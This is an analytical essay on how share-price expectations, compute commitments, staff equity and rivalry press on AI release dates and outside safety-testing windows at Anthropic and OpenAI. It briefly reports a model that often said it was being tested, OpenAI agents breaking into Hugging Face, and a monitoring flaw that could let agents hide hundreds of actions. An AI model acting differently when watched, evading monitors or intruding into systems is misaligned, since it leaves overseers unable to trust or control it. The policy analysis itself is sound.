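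The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the company thinks its rival is, and people who joined because they distrusted that rival are badly placed to judge. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If each company believes it is the careful one, they may all release early, which would raise the total risk.

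Anthropic has a serious defence in Amodei's argument that refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei adds that the risk depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back.

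There is some evidence for the influence this defence relies on. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. This is only a promise so far, but a company less prominent than Anthropic would probably not have got that response so quickly.

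Access to advanced models also helps safety research. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that current models provide a lot of evidence. This is a better argument for having been at the frontier than for racing now. A company with a lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, and Amodei called for slower progress in September. At that point, Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators and left common limits on speed to coordination with other companies and governments. At the share listing in November, Amodei went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, the Los Angeles Times reported, though the company still decides for itself what that time is necessary for.

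Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving Amodei so much of that judgment because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Even if someone sincerely believes the frontier argument, acting on it is also good for the company's revenue. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason for people without shares to check the estimates behind it.

### Dissent and departures

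Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so outsiders could ask whether it had kept that promise. Leike then joined Anthropic, which also builds advanced AI, so he was objecting to how OpenAI was building it, not to building it at all.

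Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 with a much vaguer letter. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. But he also listed achievements, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had deployed, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. It is hard to infer any particular failure in a release check from the letter.

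Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. But he had come to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

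The reaction inside Anthropic doesn't look much like groupthink. Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger, and Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). People there can evidently voice alarming views openly. But people also raised concerns through the proper channels in all three of the historical disasters, and managers overruled them. Being free to object is a much weaker check than being able to stop the work, as the carrier sailor can.

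A resignation over safety is better evidence that the person is sincere than that the danger is real. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his view of its release checks was limited. The people who leave are probably among the most worried, while those who stay may have shares to lose by speaking out. At a company of Anthropic's size, a few public departures over safety would be likely whether its checks were good or bad. Specific claims that others can verify, like Leike's about computing power, are better evidence than the number of people who quit.

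Worried people also join. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years at the funder Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. But if doubters leave faster than new ones arrive, the remaining reviewers will become more alike and more likely to share a blind spot. Some of the loss may be recoverable. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", planned to work on independent evaluations, according to Singh.

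## How investment and growth press on release decisions

Outside shareholders cannot order Anthropic to release a model. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and as a public benefit corporation it is allowed to give up some profit for its mission. Money therefore influences release dates less directly, mostly through bills that fall due whether or not a model is ready and through the possible effect of a delay on the share price. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed on 26 October and amended in November.

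### Revenue built into the share price

Anthropic's valuation rose about 28-fold in 20 months. It was $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Galileo Research (2026), and $183 billion that September. Microsoft and Nvidia then invested at a valuation of around $350 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The valuation reached $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

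The shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at $2 trillion, and closed 17% above the offer price of $83, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion. Five days later they had fallen below $83, and the valuation was $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal*. These valuations are fully diluted, which means they include shares that staff and others have yet to receive. For 20 November, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.6 trillion and a market capitalisation, which excludes those shares, of $1.2 trillion.

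Each price implies a forecast of revenue. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 15% a year for five years. A company bought at a price *V* must then be worth *V* × 1.15⁵, or about 2.01*V*. If investors at that point pay 25 times yearly profit, and the company keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it will be worth 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 times its revenue. The revenue it needs is therefore

*R* = 2.01*V* / 6.25 ≈ 0.32*V*.

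| Date | Valuation | Yearly revenue needed five years later |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $20 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $59 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $122 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $311 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $563 billion |
| 24 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $483 billion |

The table ignores dilution, the reduction in each existing owner's portion when a company issues new shares. If the number of shares grew by 3% a year, the revenue required at the first-day price would rise to about $653 billion. A profit margin of 35% would instead lower it to $402 billion. PitchBook (2026), using its own assumptions, calculated that the $965 billion price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, so the table's revenue requirements are probably somewhat low.

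Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of about $68 billion a year. Investors who bought at a $183 billion valuation needed annual revenue of $59 billion by 2030, and the company was already above that rate one year later.

This success didn't relieve the pressure, because later investors paid a price that already assumed more of it. Those who bought at $1.75 trillion need revenue to reach about eight times its third-quarter rate by 2031, which means growth of 53% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, and its own projection for 2028 would keep it ahead of that pace. (The projection is about $195 billion, judging by Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, which describes a yearly rate of $65 billion as a third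 of it.) But growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter. In October, some investors cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*.

Growth depends on having a good enough model on sale. thezvi blames the slower third quarter partly on the models, since users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If that's right, a late or disappointing release can show up in the next quarterly results, which a listed company has to publish. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also expects the listing to add a need for predictable growth and profit.

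Anthropic's run-rate revenue, one of the figures it gives investors, is especially sensitive to timing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the company multiplies usage fees from the previous 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. If a launch brings in an extra $100 million of usage fees during those 28 days, the yearly figure rises by $1.3 billion, even if interest soon fades. A company could exploit this by launching just before the window opens, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

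Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Rushing the model out for the listing should have made the gap since the previous leading model unusually short, but it was 69 days, compared with an average of 58 over the previous year. The timing doesn't suggest a rush, though the evidence is weak because nobody outside the company knows what release date it had originally planned.

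### Computing contracts

Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power even if it goes unused, while most of its customers pay according to use and can leave with little notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identifies this mismatch as a danger if demand slows. Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This statement follows fairly directly from the contracts, so it is more than the defensive boilerplate common in prospectuses.

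Press reports put the total anywhere from $450 billion to $800 billion, largely because they count different things:

- About $450 billion is The Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, as quoted by thezvi. It includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. Kahn puts cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total at up to $750 billion with leases of chips.
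- Reuters reported $518 billion in September from an earlier, confidential draft. About 80% of that was payable regardless of use or impossible to cancel, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.
- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027 to between $125 billion and $150 billion of capacity starting from 2028 to 2031.
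- MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion by including spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also reached roughly $800 billion by its own count.

On 2 November, Anthropic reported a higher total than any of these, with $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The National Law Review notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

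The timing of the payments matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion and gave a schedule. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

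These contracts make delay more expensive, but by less than their size suggests. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $5.65 billion a month, so a month's delay would cost it $565 million in sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic paid only for the computing power it used, the delay would save it $85 million, for a net loss of $480 million. Under contracts that charge whether or not it uses the computing power, it could lose the full $565 million, about 18% more.

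Even that may overstate the effect for now, because Anthropic has been short of computing power. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. While customers want more than the company can supply, it can use chips reserved for a delayed model to run older models or experiments. The pressure would increase if the new data centres opened before there was enough demand for them, because a new model would be one of the few quick ways to use the expensive idle machines.

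### Customers, suppliers and lenders

Two customers, which many people believe are SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. At the third-quarter rate, losing both would cost about $13.6 billion a year. Most other business customers are also free to leave. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract for future work, according to Kahn. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which should gradually reduce the pressure to release new models to keep them interested.

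Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, use its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warns that these companies could put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete better. Reuters reported that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Customers who use Claude through one of those platforms can probably switch to another model there easily, so Anthropic could lose sales quickly if its models were worse than competing ones.

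SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, is another supplier of computing power. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Either side could cancel an earlier agreement, for $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice (Your AI Reference, 2026). If the larger agreement has similar terms, Anthropic could get out of some of its commitments, but a direct rival could also cut off its access to chips within three months. Reliance on suppliers can therefore slow releases as well as speed them up, because a model that needs more computing power than Anthropic can get will reach users late.

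None of this proves that a customer or supplier has ever pressed Anthropic to release a model sooner. One of Anthropic's loans is tied more explicitly to revenue. Broadcom, which supplies chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes as payment for leases. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the difference would be $1.7 billion a year. The notes could also convert into shares at 15% below the market price, which would dilute the other owners. Safety decisions that lowered revenue enough to miss those conditions would therefore also raise Anthropic's interest costs.

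Anthropic also seeks new money often. From March 2025 to November 2026, it sold stakes at a new price every two to six months, so for most of that time a release was likely to influence what investors would pay in the next round. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market too, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes its warning that it may need more "sooner than expected".

### Staff shares

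Staff also have a personal interest in the share price. Shares worth $1 million at the September 2025 valuation were worth about $9.6 million on the first day of trading and $8.2 million five days later, ignoring dilution. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a listing at $1 trillion or more could make hundreds of employees millionaires.

A fall in the share price could easily cost shareholders more than the sales lost through a delay. If investors took a month's delay as a sign that Anthropic was losing its lead, and the shares fell by 5%, shareholders would lose $75 billion on paper. That is more than 130 times the $565 million of lost sales in the earlier example. An employee with $8.2 million of shares would lose $410,000. Investors might instead find the delay reassuring, or ignore it. The shares fell about 10% on 20 November in a general sell-off of technology stocks, so the effect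 of one delay could be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

Rules on when staff can sell shares may concentrate this interest around particular dates. Companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months after a listing. Anthropic let some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day and tied later sales to earnings announcements. Its schedule has about 23 possible dates or events that could free shares for sale. Someone who can sell soon after an earnings report has a reason to want that quarter to look good. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks running the offering, according to The Straits Times.

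Selling shares can also make people more independent. A researcher who has enough money to live on risks less by objecting to a release or resigning over it. The pressure is probably strongest on people whose wealth is mostly in shares they can't yet sell.

Some Anthropic staff have promised shares to charity, and the company matches donations. The matching programme led to a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Someone who has given away most of their shares won't get much richer when the price rises, but the causes they support will benefit. They therefore have less selfish reason to want a high price but still have an altruistic one, which people at a mission-driven company may find harder to recognise as a conflict of interest.

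### OpenAI's funding and listing plans

OpenAI faces many of the same pressures. According to Your AI Reference, investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025 and at $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. By the calculation used for Anthropic, OpenAI would need yearly revenue of about $274 billion by 2031 to justify the later valuation.

OpenAI had also made larger computing commitments relative to its revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion in December 2025, about 70 times its projected revenue for that year. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are about 26 times its revenue over the 12 months to September 2026. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figure is a year older and may cover different kinds of agreement. OpenAI also forecast a $74 billion operating loss for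 2028, the year Anthropic then expected to become profitable.

During its "code red" that December, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. It postponed new sources of revenue to protect its main product, so commercial pressure seems to have changed what the company built as well as how fast it worked.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". The delay was also convenient, since many other companies were pushing their listings into 2027 as markets weakened, according to The Korea Times. Waiting spares OpenAI quarterly scrutiny for a while, but the company still has to fund its commitments, and private investors also want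 growth.

### When money buys patience

Anthropic has far more cash than a company that depends on its next funding round. On 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. The share sale brought in another $93.5 billion before costs, although some of that went to existing shareholders.

Anthropic's reported losses make its finances look worse than they are. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), but most of it came from accounting adjustments. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the value of that debt rose as the company became more valuable. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic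 would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year and its costs other than computing were $25 billion a year, well above their level in the first half of 2026. The company would be $28 billion short in the first year and about $74 billion short in each year after that, as more of its computing contracts came into force. The money it held in June would last about two years and five months, and the share sale would add roughly another year.

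Anthropic can afford to hold back one model for several months, even if the delay costs it a few billion dollars, but it probably can't afford to stop growing for the rest of the decade. It therefore faces much more financial pressure to avoid a long pause than to avoid a short delay for further tests.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power at companies like Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But how cautious this is depends on the forecast, and for a company whose revenue rose 14-fold in a year, even a pessimistic forecast may assume a lot of growth.

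A company can hold back its best model without losing access to investment. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, and its valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. The restriction may have had little to do with the increase, since Anthropic was releasing other models at the time and its revenue was growing quickly. Announcing a powerful model to a small group can also impress investors before anyone else gets to use it.

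Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic tells shareholders that it must weigh their returns against its public purpose, and that its models may develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place. Warnings like these mostly protect a company from lawsuits, but they could also help managers defend delaying a release, since shareholders can't claim they weren't told that safety might cost money. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a less comforting view from David Hsu of the Wharton School, who argues that the company is asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that safety may not keep up.

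Customers may encourage patience more than shareholders do. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. A bank or a software company that builds Claude into its work has good reason to avoid a model that invents facts, leaks data or deletes files. Flexible contracts let these customers leave quickly if a bad release makes them lose trust, just as they can if a release is late.

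This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to test for faults that its customers would notice, but much less reason to test for dangers that fall mainly on other people. A customer that uses Claude to write software gains almost nothing from Anthropic's checks on whether the model could help someone else make a biological weapon, and may find the resulting filters a nuisance. A disaster would damage Anthropic's reputation too, but its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however many people are harmed.

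## How competition shortens testing

A developer able to delay a model's release by another month still has to consider what its rivals will release in that time. In game-theory models, whether this pressure leads companies to cut back on safety depends on how many rivals there are, how they regard each other and who pays for an accident.

### The race model

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model's assumptions are:

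- Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Precautions therefore cost speed, and a high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety counts.
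- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

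*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any abilities | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
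| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, information about where each team stands can also raise it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Neither reason applies if no team knows where it stands.

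However, extra teams can make the race safer when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, because the weak teams that take risks are then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

AI developers publish test scores within hours of a release, so they are probably closest to the last column. The harm in the model comes from information about who is ahead, so this isn't an argument against publishing safety test results.

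A safety mission could reduce or increase hostility toward rival developers. People who mainly want AI to go well should be glad if a rival builds it safely, but those who joined a company because they distrusted that rival may find its success hard to accept. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic suggests the second attitude, but it is one former employee's impression.

The race in the model also ends with a single winner, while real developers share the market and release a new AI system every couple of months. The model leaves out accidents caused by losing teams and customers who pay extra for reliability. I trust it much more on the direction of these effects than on their size.

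### Two firms and one market

A made-up example with two equally able firms is closer to the decision about a single release. Careful testing cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 2% but takes longer. If both firms test the same way, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. If only one tests carefully, its chance falls to 20%. Winning without an accident is worth 100, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

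- If both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49.
- If both are fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45.
- If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and the careful one 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 = 19.6.

Each firm does better by testing quickly, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a firm gets 72 by testing quickly and 49 by testing carefully. If the rival is fast, it gets 45 by testing quickly and 19.6 by testing carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms test quickly and get 45 each, although each would get 49 if both were careful.

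Now suppose each firm also loses an amount *H* from any accident, whoever causes it. This loss can be commercial. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. At a company with a safety mission, *H* also includes the harm to the public that its staff care about. As in the race model, only the winner's product can cause an accident.

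A careful firm facing a careful rival expects 49 − 0.02*H*. If it tests quickly instead, the overall risk of an accident rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, and the firm expects 72 − 0.084*H*. Testing carefully is better when 0.064*H* is more than 23, that is, when *H* is above about 359.

Against a fast rival, a fast firm expects 45 − 0.1*H* and a careful one expects 19.6 − 0.084*H*. By being careful, the firm gives up 25.4 and removes only 1.6 percentage points of risk, so being careful is now better only when *H* is above about 1,588. The threshold is so much higher because the fast rival will probably win anyway.

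Between the two thresholds, a firm is careful only if its rival is. With *H* at 800, the firm can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 33 | −47.6 |
| **Firm is fast** | 4.8 | −35 |

Both firms could now settle on care, and neither would then want to change. They could also both settle on speed, which is far worse for them. A firm should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that its rival will be careful too. If *H* is only 500, that threshold rises to about 66%.

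Even the lower threshold is high. An accident has to hurt the firm 3.6 times as much as a safe win would help it. Companies can't lose more than they own, which is one of the reasons Trout gives for expecting firms to take too little care. A firm that has staked most of its value on the race is therefore unlikely to reach 359 through concern for its own money. A mission could get it there, so a mission may matter a great deal for testing. But unless the mission is extremely strong, the same firm will still speed up when its rival does. Its staff can believe exactly what they believed before. (Some developers' safety frameworks have clauses that loosen the requirements if rivals go ahead, which is much the same policy in writing.)

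Each firm therefore benefits from knowing that the other is testing properly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that developers test models jointly and agree to pause if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. However, US competition law may treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion, and developers may avoid cooperating even where it would be legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allows.

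### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the report, says testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

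OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair explanation for part of the change, since a computer can run a known test much faster than people can. It helps less with finding a danger that nobody has thought to test for, and finding such a danger is presumably what took two months with GPT-4.

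The time outside testers get is easier to check, because developers often publish it. The table's figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and checked only some by hand. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
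| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | a week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
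| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing windows were already short in 2024 and have varied between a few days and three weeks since then, so these figures don't show a steady decline. They also don't fully match the Financial Times story, because METR had longer than "days" to test o3, though other testers may not have.

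Anthropic, the developer best known for its safety mission, gave its outside testers about a week or less in every case listed, while OpenAI sometimes gave theirs two or three weeks. But the testers did different work, and these periods don't include the companies' own tests.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 working days for most model evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. But a longer window can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the testers end up examining a different one.

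The recommended 20 working days of outside testing would be hard to fit into the current pace of releases. Anthropic has recently averaged 58 days, or roughly 41 working days, between leading models, so the testing would take up about half of each gap, although it could overlap with other work.

Apollo Research's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of an evaluator running out of time. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo found that the model often said it was being tested, so ordinary tests would reveal little about how it behaved outside them. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment.

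Anthropic's testers also worked "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, according to the company's system card. Anthropic thought the risk was small for this model and went ahead with the release, but warned that teams in future "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It deserves credit for publishing this.

By July 2026, some testers had only days to test a model where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so they can do less in those days than they could with full access. Good tests have also become expensive. One evaluation company wanted to use undisclosed software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers can't easily insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, who used to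 work at METR, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side".

The most direct evidence that a release date overrode a safety concern involves OpenAI. Months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees spoke anonymously, and OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. But the Times had seen messages, so this is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture.

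The incident seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to OpenAI, and monitors its staff's use of models wherever those models have tools. It has also let outsiders in for longer:

- METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.
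- In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo will have six people there for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who also thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

These reviews cover OpenAI's training and monitoring over a period and don't guarantee more time before any particular release. Still, they show that testing can get longer while competition stays fierce. In terms of the example, the break-in probably raised OpenAI's estimate of how likely an accident was or how bad one would be.

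Governments have also affected testing times, in both directions. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review lasts at most 30 days, down from 90, and describes an administration trying not to slow American developers while Chinese ones advance quickly. The UK's institute has lost access to some models for reasons other than commercial rivalry. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold later models from the institute until US officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

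Competition need not explain every short test. A company that releases six small updates a year can reasonably spend less time testing each one than it would testing a big new model. There is good evidence that outside tests are short, but the evidence that competition is the reason comes mostly from insiders at OpenAI. Nobody has shown how long the same companies would test if they had no competitors.

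### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Companies that build self-driving cars have faced a similar choice between more testing and an earlier launch, and some of the results are now known.

Uber had a strong reason to develop self-driving cars quickly. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said in 2016 that the company's survival depended on the technology, since a rival with driverless taxis could undercut it. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

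The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when the computer was driving. It had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, and the one in this car was looking at a phone.

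The board named the operator's inattention as the main cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time. The board did not list competition among the causes, so the link between Kalanick's fears and these decisions is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Uber sold the unit in December 2020.

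Cruise, which General Motors controlled, won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, and was also expanding into other cities. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

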